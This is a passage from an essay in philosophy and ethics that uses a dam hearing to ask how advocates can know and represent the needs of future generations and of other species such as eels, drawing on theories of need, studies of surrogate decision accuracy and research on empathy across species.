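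Under this approach, the official at the hearing would ask which decision is easier to reverse. People in 2100 could still build a dam if the panel refuses this one, but they couldn't bring back an eel population that had died out because of it, even if they could remove the dam. The official could therefore ask the panel to wait, or to make the company set aside money for removing the dam, without knowing whether people in 2100 will prefer lakes or rivers.

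But refusing the dam also removes options. If the valley needs the electricity to pay for a hospital, people who die in 2050 for lack of one will have gained little from keeping the choice of a dam open. Someone who tries to predict future needs will at least consider the need for a hospital.

Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey also report an objection from the political theorist Anja Karnein. Respecting people's autonomy normally means respecting their preferences rather than substituting our own judgement. If the people of 2100 would rather have had a richer valley with fewer choices, an official who had kept the valley poor to preserve their choices would have imposed his own values on them after all.

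Prediction works best for needs that won't change much and for people who will live fairly soon. It works badly for tastes that the decision itself will create and for effects that nobody can estimate. Howarth (1992) argued that cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's expected gains and losses, has limited ability to handle the uncertainty and questions of fairness between generations raised by problems such as radioactive waste and climate change.

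An advocate can use both strategies, but they shouldn't carry equal authority. Beyleveld and colleagues suggest strong legal protection for future people's basic rights and only an advisory role for anyone trying to anticipate their preferences. Under this scheme, the official could ask a court to block a reservoir that would poison the valley's drinking water, but could only advise the panel that people might miss the river.

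The eels are an intermediate case. Their disappearance might not violate any person's basic rights, but nobody in 2100 could undo it. A power to delay decisions might suit such cases. Zwarthoed describes a proposal by the political theorist Kristian Skagen Ekeli to let elected representatives of future people postpone a harmful law for two years or until after the next election. With a similar power over the dam, the official could give the panel time to find out whether the eels would survive.

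## Are any needs universal and beyond debate?

An advocate can more easily defend the claim that people in 2100 will need clean water than the claim that they will miss the river. If everyone accepted a list of such basic needs, whether for future people or for eels, she could cite it, and that part of her case wouldn't depend on trusting her judgement about those who can't correct her.

The best-known statement of what the living owe to later generations is based on needs. In 1987 the World Commission on Environment and Development, a United Nations body chaired by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland, published *Our Common Future*. It defined sustainable development as development that "meets the needs of the present" without making future generations less able "to meet their own needs". The commission gave overriding priority to the essential needs of the world's poor, and named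 food, clothing, shelter, jobs, energy, water and sanitation as examples.

Gough (2014), in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, complains that the commission put needs at the centre of its report but never explained what they are. The commission offered no test for telling a need from anything else, and its own examples show why that matters. Nobody can live without food, but children and pensioners often live well without a job. Adults mostly need jobs because wages are how people get food and shelter where they live.

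Some economists would rather leave needs out. Gough quotes the Nobel laureate Robert Solow, who held that "we do not owe to the future any particular thing", only the capacity to be as well off as we are. On this view, the dam company could spoil the valley's water so long as it left people rich enough to make up for it. Gough replies that needs don't substitute for each other, since more schooling does nothing for someone who is ill from lack of vitamin C. Money is more flexible than schooling because it can buy a water treatment plant, but it helps only if it buys clean water. So people in 2100 do seem to need at least one particular thing, clean water.

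### What it takes to need something

The British philosopher David Wiggins proposed a test for needs in the 1980s, which *To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) sets out in detail. Under this test, a person needs something if she has it in every realistic future in which she escapes harm, and there is at least one such future. Without that last condition, someone who was certain to be harmed would count as needing everything. A diabetic who will fall ill without insulin therefore needs insulin, but she doesn't need a particular brand if another would work just as well.

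In Feinberg's stronger sense of "need", a being needs something if going without it harms that being. The political theorist Brian Barry thought even this sense was incomplete, because a claim of need always depends on some further purpose, and only the purpose matters. For example, an arsonist's need for a match is no reason to give him one. Wiggins answered that avoiding harm is already part of what "need" means in the sense that matters morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of a baby who needs a clean nappy, where asking what the baby needs it for would suggest not knowing what a baby is.

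Whether something is a need depends on which futures count as realistic. Wiggins excluded futures that break physical laws or that nobody could seriously expect given the economy, technology and politics of the time. He also excluded futures that social norms rule out, so a person needs money for shoes even though she could steal them. Suppose the dam company tells the hearing that the valley's hospital needs the dam. This is true only if the hospital could not get electricity another way in any realistic future. The company would therefore have a much stronger case if it persuaded the panel that wind turbines were politically impossible.

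The same condition makes the test hard to apply to the distant future. Nobody knows what technology will be available in 10,000 years, so an advocate can't say which things will have no alternative. She can be fairly confident only about needs that come from having a human body.

Colton thinks Wiggins's test is too strict. Someone who wakes up in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt could be saved by a campfire, warm clothes or a dune buggy. The test therefore implies that she doesn't need any of them, only something that will keep her warm or take her to safety. It also seems to imply that nobody needs a vaccine, because plenty of unvaccinated people never catch the disease. Colton would instead ask whether lacking the thing would make a person's life worse in a way that counts as harm. Where there is only a risk of harm, he would compare how well her life could be expected to go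 with and without it.

The point about risk matters to anyone who speaks about dams. People living below one need a sound spillway, though in most years they would come to no harm without it. The desert example is less of a problem for an advocate. It may be odd to tell a freezing woman that she doesn't need a fire, but in a public decision it helps to say first that she needs warmth and then argue about how to provide it.

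### Health and autonomy

We can use Wiggins's test to check whether something is a need, but it doesn't produce a list. Len Doyal and Ian Gough tried to derive one in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991). A nun and a racing driver may have very different aims, but both must be able to form aims, work out how to achieve them and act. Doyal and Gough define serious harm as being fundamentally unable to pursue one's own idea of a good life, and universal needs as whatever everyone must have to avoid that harm.

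Doyal and Gough then ask what that includes. People need physical health, not just survival, because someone in a deep coma is alive but can't pursue anything. People also need autonomy, which the two define as the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. Autonomy depends on a person's mental health, how well she understands the culture she lives in, and her opportunities to do things that matter there.

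Gough argues that health is a universal need even though cultures have different ideas of it. For example, tuberculosis disables people everywhere, and they try to get rid of it, even if they disagree completely about what it is and what causes it. He makes a similar argument about severe depression, which involves hopelessness and lack of energy in every culture, however people explain it.

"Health" is too general to guide a government, so Doyal and Gough add eleven intermediate needs, which any way of life has to provide for. Six of them mainly protect health:

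- nutritious food and clean water
- protective housing
- a safe place to work
- safe surroundings to live in
- safe birth control and childbearing
- appropriate health care

The other five mainly protect autonomy:

- security in childhood
- close relationships
- physical security
- economic security
- appropriate education

Goods such as food improve health or autonomy only up to a point. An extra meal greatly helps a starving person but does nothing for a well-fed one. Doyal and Gough define "enough" as the point where more stops helping.

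The argument is very convincing about health but somewhat less so about autonomy, because it shows that everyone needs some autonomy but not how much. Gough also describes a higher level, critical autonomy, which is the ability to question the rules of one's own culture and work with others to change them. A contented member of a strict religious community might say she doesn't need it. She could be mistaken, but that would be much harder to demonstrate than a disease such as tuberculosis.

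Other philosophers have drawn up somewhat different lists. David Braybrooke asked what people must have to act as citizens, parents, householders and workers, and his list includes recreation and sexual activity. David Miller distinguishes basic needs, which people have in any society, from societal needs, such as literacy in a technologically advanced country. According to Gough, the researcher Sabina Alkire found thirty-nine lists of what human development consists of, and the nine she studied in detail overlapped widely. This overlap is reassuring, but the lists may not be independent, since the people who wrote them had presumably read some of the others. Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, notes that philosophers who work on needs typically think one class of them has special moral weight. They agree that this class includes food and water, but disagree about what else belongs in it.

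Gough expects future people to have the same basic needs as people today until the human genetic make-up changes significantly. The past supports this view, since people 10,000 years ago also needed food, water, warmth and someone to look after them when they were small, and they had to learn how to live in their society even though it had no schools. The ways people meet these needs have changed. For example, many adults can now digest fresh milk properly, which most adults then could not.

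### A need and the ways of meeting it

The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef made this distinction central to his work in the 1980s. He thought all humans share nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. The ways of meeting these needs, which he called satisfiers, differ between cultures and periods. In his scheme, even food is a satisfier of the need for subsistence rather than a need itself.

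Max-Neef also pointed out that a satisfier for one need can affect others. Breastfeeding meets a baby's needs for subsistence, protection and affection. An arms race is supposed to meet a need for protection, but it can leave everyone less safe and poorer. So even when a need is real, a proposed satisfier may not meet it, and may make other needs easier or harder to meet.

Doyal and Gough treat food as an intermediate need, while Max-Neef treats it as a way of meeting the need for subsistence. The difference probably doesn't matter much, because either way a claim becomes more informative to the panel, and easier to dispute, as it moves from subsistence to food and then to the valley's wheat fields.

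### How much energy does a decent life take?

Climate researchers have tried to quantify needs. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used decent living standards, which include nutrition, shelter, clothing, health care, education and mobility. Someone has to choose satisfiers, the specific means of meeting each need, before anyone can calculate how much energy these standards require.

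In *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimated how much energy it would take to give everyone a decent living in 2050. They allowed each person 15 square metres of floor space, 50 litres of clean water a day and 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. They also included hospitals, schools, a phone for everyone over ten and a laptop for each household. Their estimate was an average of 15.3 gigajoules per person per year, or about 4,250 kilowatt-hours. At that level, the world would use over 60 per cent less energy than it did when they wrote, despite having more people.

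The estimate assumes that the world replaces or rebuilds nearly all its housing, adopts the most efficient technology available and shares consumption almost equally. It therefore shows what is technically possible, but gives little indication of what is likely. Someone who thinks 15 square metres is too cramped would also get a higher figure.

Since 2008, researchers for the Minimum Income Standard, a British project, have asked groups of ordinary people what a household needs for an acceptable minimum standard of living. Gough (2023), in *Sufficiency as a Value Standard*, reports that the groups have reached an impressive consensus. But he cites a calculation that if everyone in Britain lived at this minimum, the country's greenhouse gas emissions would fall by only 37 per cent, to 7.3 tonnes per person. Cutting them quickly to one tonne per person, without changing how the country works,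 would mean giving up cars, imported foods and other things the groups had agreed were necessary.

One of these estimates is in energy and the other in emissions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. They also start from different conditions. The British groups said what people need in Britain as it is, where a family in a village without buses can hardly do without a car, while Millward-Hopkins and his colleagues redesigned the houses and transport first. A good bus service can turn a car from a necessity into a convenience without changing anyone's need to get to work. Decisions made today therefore can't do much to change the basic needs of people in 2100, but they will strongly affect how hard those needs are to meet.

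### Do other species have the same needs?

Doyal and Gough's argument applies only to beings with a vision of the good, which eels don't have. Wiggins's test covers eels because it refers only to harm, and an eel without oxygen is harmed in every realistic future.

McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, goes further and attributes needs to plants and other organisms that feel nothing. A plant needs sunlight whatever goals it or anyone else has. McLeod also denies that people feel their own needs. They feel thirst, which is usually a sign that they need water. But a drug can make someone thirsty who doesn't need a drink, and a man with a stomach injury may feel thirsty when drinking would be dangerous. In McLeod's view, people know their own needs the same way they know each other's, by inferring them from signs and symptoms or by being told.

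If this is right, an advocate for eels is in a less unusual position than it seems. A woman who knows she is short of vitamin D almost certainly learned it from a doctor or a blood test, and a biologist can find out what eels are short of in a similar way. Unlike the eels, though, she can report her symptoms and complain if the treatment doesn't work.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities for humans, which are real opportunities to do or be something important, such as being healthy, playing, or forming attachments to others. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) and later *Justice for Animals*, she extends this approach to other species, arguing that each sentient animal should have the opportunity to live a life characteristic of its kind. What an animal needs therefore depends on how its species lives. An elephant needs a social group, for example, but an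 adult tiger mostly doesn't.

This prevents people from judging every animal by a human list and deals well with individual differences. Some mink never go into the water even when they can, so it is hard to say that every mink needs to swim. A capability is an opportunity, so a farmer could owe all his mink a pool without having to make them use it. He would still need evidence that the opportunity mattered to them.

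It is less clear which parts of a characteristic life deserve protection. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, but nobody thinks a wildlife park should provide cubs for them to kill. Nussbaum accepts that people must evaluate an animal's capacities as well as describe them. She mentions a zoo that gave its tiger a large ball on a rope to attack instead of a gazelle. If the tiger mainly needs to use its strength and hunting skills, the ball may be a good satisfier. But people judged what the tiger gets from hunting, and they might have been wrong.

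### Multispecies sustainability

Nussbaum's approach protects individual animals one at a time. Rupprecht, Vervoort and colleagues (2020), in *Multispecies sustainability*, think this whole way of separating needs is a mistake. They want to rewrite the Brundtland definition to cover the "interdependent, and irreducibly inseparable needs of all species", now and in the future. They propose six principles:

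1. No species can meet its needs unless other species meet theirs.
2. Well-being comes from relations that all the species involved help to shape, so somebody should represent other species in human decisions.
3. Well-being isn't a fixed stock of resources, so people are wrong to think they can maximise their own at other species' expense.
4. These relations are too complex for anyone to manage from the top.
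5. Only systems that adapt and regulate themselves can meet such varied needs, which means leaving each species enough freedom to meet its own.
6. Species anticipate the future in different ways, and people should draw on those abilities as well as their own.

The fourth principle uses a rule from the study of control systems, that a controller must be at least as varied as what it controls. A thermostat can manage a room's temperature because that is only one variable. A government department trying to direct every relation between the plants, insects and microbes in a valley would need to be about as complicated as the valley.

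Rupprecht and colleagues argue that even people who care only about humans should accept the principles, because human well-being depends on other living things. For example, people exposed to a greater variety of microbes are less likely to have allergies. The researchers also spent two years studying people who keep Japanese honeybees, and used what they learned to draw up a policy framework that sets lower and upper limits for bees, beekeepers, residents and governments. With it, a council could see, for instance, how residents' fear of stings might lead to rules that made beekeeping impossible.

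The facts about dependence are important, but the first principle is too strong. The Guinea worm is a parasite that grows inside people and comes out painfully through the skin. Health workers have almost wiped it out, and the people it used to infect are better off, even though the worm's needs aren't being met. Rupprecht and colleagues would treat no species as expendable, because people may not understand what depends on a given species. That is a good reason for care, but the benefits of getting rid of the worm are much better established than any hidden harm.

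The third principle is also hard to apply in one of their own scenarios, where resources shrink and people have to decide whose needs come first. They think mutual flourishing remains possible in the long run, but the people at the hearing have to decide about one dam now.

The argument from human dependence is a weak defence for eels in particular. If the valley's people and other wildlife would manage well enough without eels, the argument gives the panel little reason to save them. The eels' advocate would do better to argue that the dam harms eels and that this harm matters even if nobody else loses anything.

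### Comparing needs across kinds of being

The table lists seven candidate needs and shows whether each kind of being would suffer serious harm if they were not met. For ecosystems, the only possible test is whether the system would change its character, since a river valley probably has no interests of its own.

| Candidate need | Humans now | Future humans | Mammals | Insects | Plants | Ecosystems |
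|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and nutrients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though some adults never eat | Yes, from light and minerals | Character depends on the supply |
| Water | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some mostly from food | Yes, often from food | Yes | Character depends on the supply |
| Tolerable temperature | Yes; clothes and buildings help | Yes; technology may help more | Yes; the range varies | Yes; the range varies | Yes; some need a cold winter | Species change as it warms or cools |
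| Habitat | Yes, a safe place to live | Yes | Yes | Yes; young and adults may need different ones | Yes, and they can't move | Doesn't apply |
| Freedom from injury | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, whether or not it hurts | Partly; grasses survive grazing | Some depend on fires or floods |
| Company | Yes, at least in childhood | Very probably | The young need a mother; adults vary | Yes for honeybees, no for many others | No, though many need pollinators | Doesn't apply |
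| Control over one's life | Yes, but how much is disputed | Probably | Probably, in matters they understand | Unknown | No | Doesn't apply |

The needs in the first three rows are the closest to universal among living things, but even they must be worded carefully. Adult eels stop feeding before they migrate to the sea, and travel thousands of kilometres on stored fat. They still need energy, but an advocate who told the panel that the eels swimming past the dam needed food would be wrong. The amount of water that keeps a willow healthy would rot a cactus. Oxygen is poisonous to some bacteria, though people tend to think of it as necessary for life.

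The needs further down the table are less widely shared. A honeybee can't survive for long without its colony, but many solitary bees live without company. Control over one's life makes sense as a need only for a being that can want things and choose between them. The evidence for this need in mammals comes mostly from studies like those on mink, and nobody knows how much of it applies to beetles.

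The needs in the ecosystem column can also conflict with those in the other columns. Some pines release their seeds only when a fire heats their cones, so a fire that kills the standing trees and many of the animals among them may keep the place a pine forest. Saying that the forest "needs" fire doesn't show that anyone should light one.

A "yes" in the table also doesn't show how much a need matters. Grass and people both need water, but only people suffer from thirst. Whether a being is sentient greatly affects what others owe it, even when its biological needs are equally clear.

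### What can an advocate treat as settled?

Suppose the official tells the panel that the company must not flood an old landfill site, because future people need clean drinking water. This combines three claims:

- **Existence:** people in 2100 will need clean drinking water.
- **Satisfier:** they should get it from this valley, which means keeping the landfill dry.
- **Priority:** their need for it outweighs the benefits of the dam.

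Only the claim about existence comes close to being non-debatable. Nobody has a serious argument against it, and the panel would waste its time asking for one. It has this status because the evidence for it is so strong, and claims about less obvious needs must meet the same standard. In 1928 the American psychologist John B. Watson advised parents not to hug or kiss their children. Later research on children in institutions showed that they can fare very badly without affection from a steady carer. If people in the 1920s had drawn up a list of children's needs and closed it to debate, they might have left out affection, one of the most important.

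Claims that a need exists are therefore safest when they are general and well supported by biology. Humans and other mammals need food, water, a tolerable temperature and freedom from serious injury, and this is beyond reasonable doubt for as long as their bodies work in roughly the same way. The same is true of human children's need for affection. Exactly how much control an adult needs over her life, and whether mink need to swim, are open to reasonable doubt.

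People can nearly always debate satisfiers. The company might propose removing the landfill, or piping in water from another valley, and the official would have to show that these plans were worse. Insulin is one exception, because people with type 1 diabetes at present have no good substitute for it. A route to the sea is nearly another for eels that are ready to breed, because they spawn there, but the company could still argue for a bypass or a lorry. Researchers can investigate whether eels survive the journey by lorry in good enough condition to breed.

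Agreement about needs does least to settle claims about priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two hungry people who need another 1,000 and 500 kilocalories a day, with only 600 to share between them. Dividing the food in proportion to their needs gives them 400 and 200, leaving the hungrier person 600 short and the other 300 short. Equalizing the shortfall gives them 550 and 50, leaving each 450 short. People can agree on exactly what both need and still disagree about which division is fair.

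Gough thinks meeting needs should come before satisfying wants when the two conflict. That is surely right for starvation, but the encyclopedia gives a case from the philosopher James Griffin that makes it doubtful as a general rule. A group of scholars can have either exercise equipment, which would improve their health, or a library extension, which they prefer. It would be strange to insist on the equipment just because health, unlike books, is a need.

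Wiggins distinguished how bad it would be to go without something from how urgently it is needed, and asked whether the need could change or something else could take its place. The scholars' need for exercise isn't very grave, and a walk could meet it. The need for safe drinking water is grave, and nothing can replace the water. These distinctions give the official a reason to put water ahead of many other things, though the panel would still have to decide what to do if the dam's electricity would also save lives.

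Advocates will be tempted to treat their preferred way of meeting a need as if it were as certain as the need itself. For example, an advocate may say that future generations need energy, which is true, and then that they need nuclear power or a particular dam, as if this were the same claim. A panel can guard against this by asking each advocate to state the need without mentioning how she would prefer to meet it. If she can't, she is probably describing a satisfier (a way of meeting a need) rather than a need.

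### Who gets to interpret needs?

The American philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in "Talking about Needs" (1989) that people who agree on a general need can still disagree about what it involves. She accepted that homeless people in a cold climate need shelter, but not everyone agrees whether that means a bed in a hostel, help with the rent, a permanent home or a job. Fraser objected to theories that take the need as given and cover only how to distribute whatever meets it, because they leave out who had the power to define the need.

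Fraser described three successive struggles over a need: whether it is a public matter, what it consists of, and whether anyone will provide for it. Violence against wives was long considered a private matter in the United States, until feminists made it a political issue. They set up refuges, where women helped each other and discussed what had happened to them. Public money then brought in professional social workers, who tended to treat the women as clients in need of therapy. Nobody had denied that the women needed help, but what counted as help had changed, and the women had lost much of their say in it.

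Doyal writes in *Thinking about Human Need* that self-proclaimed authorities have traditionally used the word "need" to justify their power over other people, sometimes with outrageous results. But he and Gough don't reject the idea of universal needs. If needs were only whatever a society said they were, nobody could object when a government declared that its poor didn't need doctors.

Gough's main reply is that political debate should be about satisfiers, the means of meeting needs. He and Doyal recommend a "dual strategy" that combines expert knowledge with that of the people whose needs are in question. Everyone should be ready to compromise about how to meet a need, but not about the general character of basic needs. In the refuges, the women's need for safety would not be negotiable, but they would have a large say in whether they got therapy, money or somewhere to live.

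This is a good reply to a relativist, but Fraser wasn't one. She thought some interpretations of needs were better than others, and wanted to judge them partly by how fair and inclusive the discussion had been and partly by whether the results disadvantaged some groups. Her disagreement with Doyal and Gough is therefore narrower than it first appears, and is mostly about who decides where the need stops and the satisfier begins.

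Whether something is classified as a need or as a satisfier, meaning one way of meeting a need, can matter a great deal. When officials moved to evict forest families from Nagarhole to protect tigers, they could have said that the families needed housing and that houses elsewhere would do. The families could have replied that they needed that forest, because their food, their work and their dead were there. Once officials classify the forest as one satisfier among others, they have already partly justified the eviction. No list of universal needs can show whether they classified it correctly, and the families are much better placed to explain what they would lose.

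Fraser's objection is even more serious when the beings concerned can't take part. The dual strategy requires both expert knowledge and the experience of those whose needs are in question, and an advocate for eels has only the first. Mink can show a little of what they experience by pushing at weighted doors, but people in 2100 can't tell us anything about their lives. Their advocates may have to consult people with the most similar experience today, such as those who already live with contaminated water.

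The needs of absent beings are as real as anyone else's, but there is less to stop an advocate from choosing a convenient way of meeting them. A biologist who works for a dam company can say with complete confidence that eels need to reach the sea. If she adds that lorries will carry them there, a panel hearing her should treat this as the company's proposal and ask somebody else to check it.

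## Does interpretation get harder the more different and distant the being is?

The evidence supports only part of the intuition that an advocate will understand her own husband better than an eel, and today's eels better than people living 10,000 years from now. If the intuition is right, the panel at the dam hearing should trust advocates less the further the beings they speak for are from an ordinary living human. Relatives are a good place to start because they have often known the person they speak for for decades, and researchers can check their answers.

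### How well do people speak for their own relatives?

To test how well relatives judge what an unconscious patient would have chosen, researchers ask a patient who can still answer whether she would want treatment in a given scenario, such as a coma after a major stroke. They separately ask her relative to predict her answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, pooled 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

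Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and talking about treatment beforehand didn't help. Later work is a little more encouraging. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 articles and found a median accuracy of 71 per cent. Five of the articles found that planning or discussion did help. In one experiment with only 14 pairs, every surrogate who watched a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. Some mistakes may therefore come from misunderstanding the situation rather than the patient. Another study in the review found that spouses predicted better than adult children, which fits the idea that distance matters, though spouses also usually live with the patient.

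Knowing the patient personally seems to help surprisingly little. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared surrogates with a rule that used no information about the patient's character. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. It was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4 per cent.

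Both scores are high partly because most people want the same things. In a study of stroke treatment, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Their surrogates predicted 96 per cent of the answers correctly, since nearly everyone wanted the drug. But the surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

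*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over, who judged how important various things would be to their partners at the end of life. When judging whether choosing where to die mattered to their partner, 41.8 per cent were wrong, compared with 7.5 per cent for living without pain. More than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

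So people are good at predicting wishes that nearly everyone shares but bad at predicting where an individual differs. This helps the eels' advocate somewhat, because she doesn't have to know what one particular eel wants. Her claim that eels need to reach the sea to breed is more like the claim that a husband wants to avoid pain than the claim that he wants to die at home.

Surrogates can at least draw on what other patients say. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a 2014 proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler to improve on simple rules by using large surveys to link people's treatment wishes to their age, religion and other characteristics. Nobody can survey eels or the people of 2100, so their advocates need another way to find out what they have in common.

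### Evidence, motivation and correction

A surrogate may be wrong because she lacks evidence or because she has trouble acting on the evidence she has. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people thought they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. That is a failure of motivation, even if the surrogate means well. An unconscious patient can't correct either kind of mistake.

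These three things don't always get worse together as beings become more distant. A grandmother may care deeply about her descendants in 2100 but know almost nothing about how they will live, and caring more won't help her find out. Similarly, more research won't make an indifferent advocate care. If a claim about an absent being is unreliable, it therefore helps to know which of the three has failed.

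### Bats, eels and ticks

*What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974), makes the best-known argument that difference limits understanding. Nagel held that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Most bats find their way by sonar, shrieking and listening for the echoes, and no human sense works like that. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching insects in their mouth, but this shows only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. To know what it is like for the bat, we would have to take up its point of view, and we have only our own experience to build from. Nagel thought that the more a creature differs from us, the less success we should expect.

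Nagel still thought we could tell from bats' bodies and behaviour that they feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger, though not exactly what those experiences are like. He also allowed that understanding comes in degrees. Blind people who detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, for example, might be able to imagine roughly what sonar is like. The problem also arises between humans, since Nagel couldn't know what life is like for someone deaf and blind from birth.

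An advocate can do a lot with this kind of general knowledge. Eels have a very keen sense of smell and can probably detect the Earth's magnetic field, and the biologist has no idea what either sense feels like to an eel. She can still tell the panel that turbine blades kill eels and that an injured eel probably feels pain. Nagel's problem matters more if the panel asks how much an eel suffers during two hours in a lorry. The biologist could measure the eel's stress hormones, but she couldn't work out from them how bad the stress feels.

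A being's difference from us may weaken our motivation to help it more than our ability to interpret its needs. In *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) showed people pairs of photographs drawn from 52 species, including humans, many other animals, four plants and a fungus. Each person judged 22 pairs. Some chose the organism whose feelings they thought they could understand better, while others chose the one they would save if both were in danger of death. Of the 3,509 participants, the researchers kept the 2,347 adults from European countries who gave complete and reasonably consistent answers.

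A species' empathy score was the proportion of times people chose it when it appeared. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91 and tended to be lower for species whose ancestors separated from ours longer ago. The decline stopped at roughly 611 million years, and people felt they understood a scallop about as little as they understood a plant. Choices about which species to save followed much the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two scores, but people were unusually reluctant to save a tick and unusually willing to save an oak.

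Miralles and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood each species, but didn't check whether they were right. The participants saw only photographs, so they were probably responding to how human each organism looked. Miralles and colleagues point out that looks are an imperfect guide even to kinship, since a coelacanth looks more like a trout but is more closely related to us than to trout. Their results suggest that a panel of ordinary Europeans would probably start out with less sympathy for eels than for otters, but don't show that advocates know less about eels.

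The panel's sympathies could change. Ragusa (2025) reports in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* that people often feel more compassion for octopuses, bees and fish after learning about their intelligence, cooperation or care for their young. The biologist might increase the panel's compassion for the eels by describing how far they swim to breed.

### Will people want the same things in ten years?

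People's preferences can change even when their bodies don't. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their wishes for end-of-life care unpredictably. A surrogate who knew such a patient's wishes perfectly a few years earlier could still get the final decision wrong.

People also seem to underestimate how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked some adults how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they would change in the next ten. They compared, for example, 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories of the same decade of life. Across studies of more than 19,000 people, participants predicted less change in their personality, values and preferences than people ten years older reported.

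In one of these studies, 170 people said how much they would pay today for a concert ticket. Those who imagined seeing their current favourite band in ten years' time would pay $129 on average. Those who imagined a concert in the coming week by the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier would pay $80.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that people may misremember how much they changed. Quoidbach and his colleagues had partly anticipated this by using a separate survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the two sets of scores matched at 0.52. The scores people remembered matched their current ones at 0.51, so memory seemed fairly accurate. The scores people predicted matched at 0.65, which means they expected too little change.

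Other researchers later used the same survey to argue that most people either predicted their future life satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* that this analysis had looked at averages, which can stay nearly constant while individuals change. Among the 3,909 people they followed, life satisfaction changed more than the participants had predicted, except perhaps for the oldest.

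In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. Participants rated personality among the least changeable. But long-term data on 166,971 people in four countries showed that it changes about as much as characteristics such as income and life satisfaction, and often more. The tendency to expect little change may not be universal. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected their values to change less in the next decade than in the last, while Chinese participants expected about the same amount of change.

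None of this research asked anyone to predict the preferences of people who don't exist yet. But an advocate who can't foresee her own taste in music ten years ahead should be careful about telling a panel what strangers will enjoy in 2100. She may predict strangers' preferences slightly better than her own. In *You'll Change More Than I Will* (Renoult and others, 2016), an experiment cited by Quoidbach and colleagues, people expected more change in others' preferences than in their own. The comparison with lifts is also mildly encouraging, because an advocate for future people has to predict the preferences of a population, and averages can be steadier than individuals.

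But averages change too. For centuries many Europeans thought marshes were unhealthy and should be drained, and some of their descendants now pay to flood them again. A planning official in 1750 could have correctly predicted that people today would still need food, but would have been badly wrong to predict that they would be grateful for every drained marsh.

### A warning for the next 10,000 years

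At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, the United States government buries plutonium-contaminated waste from its weapons programme in salt beds about 650 metres underground. Federal rules require it to consider the next 10,000 years. In the early 1990s, the government's Sandia National Laboratories asked two teams of experts to design markers that would stop people from digging or drilling there by accident. The teams included a linguist, anthropologists, astronomers and an architect.

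The teams couldn't assume that anyone would still read English. The oldest known writing is only a little over 5,000 years old, and some ancient scripts remain undeciphered. They therefore proposed giving the same warning in several ways, including threatening earthworks, pictures of frightened and sick faces, and inscriptions in several languages. One team wanted the site itself to convey that "This place is not a place of honor".

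The designers could be confident about what future people would need. About three-quarters of the plutonium-239 in the radioactive material will remain after 10,000 years, and breathing it in will be dangerous for anyone with a body like ours. Predicting how people would interpret the warning was much harder. Giant spikes might frighten them away, but might also convince them that something valuable lay underneath. People broke into the Egyptian pyramids, and archaeologists now dig up places that earlier people wanted left alone.

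Designers can test a marker on people from different cultures today, which should catch some mistakes, but they will never find out whether it worked on people 10,000 years from now. Although nobody can correct the advocate over such a period, her claim about plutonium is still much better supported than any claim about what a spike will mean.

### A guilty dog and a strange octopus

Dogs have lived with humans for many thousands of years, so if closeness made interpretation reliable, people should be very good at understanding them. Many owners say their dog looks guilty when it has misbehaved. In *Disambiguating the "guilty look"* (2009), the American psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested this with 14 dogs. Each owner told their dog not to eat a treat and then left the room. Horowitz varied whether the dog had a chance to eat the treat and what the owner believed had happened.

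In one experiment, dogs looked no guiltier when they had disobeyed than when they hadn't. They looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, and scolding had a stronger effect on dogs that had obeyed. Scientific American's *Do Dogs Feel Guilty?* suggests that dogs may learn the look because it cuts a scolding short. The experiment shows that owners can't rely on the look to tell what a dog has done, though it doesn't prove that dogs never feel guilt.

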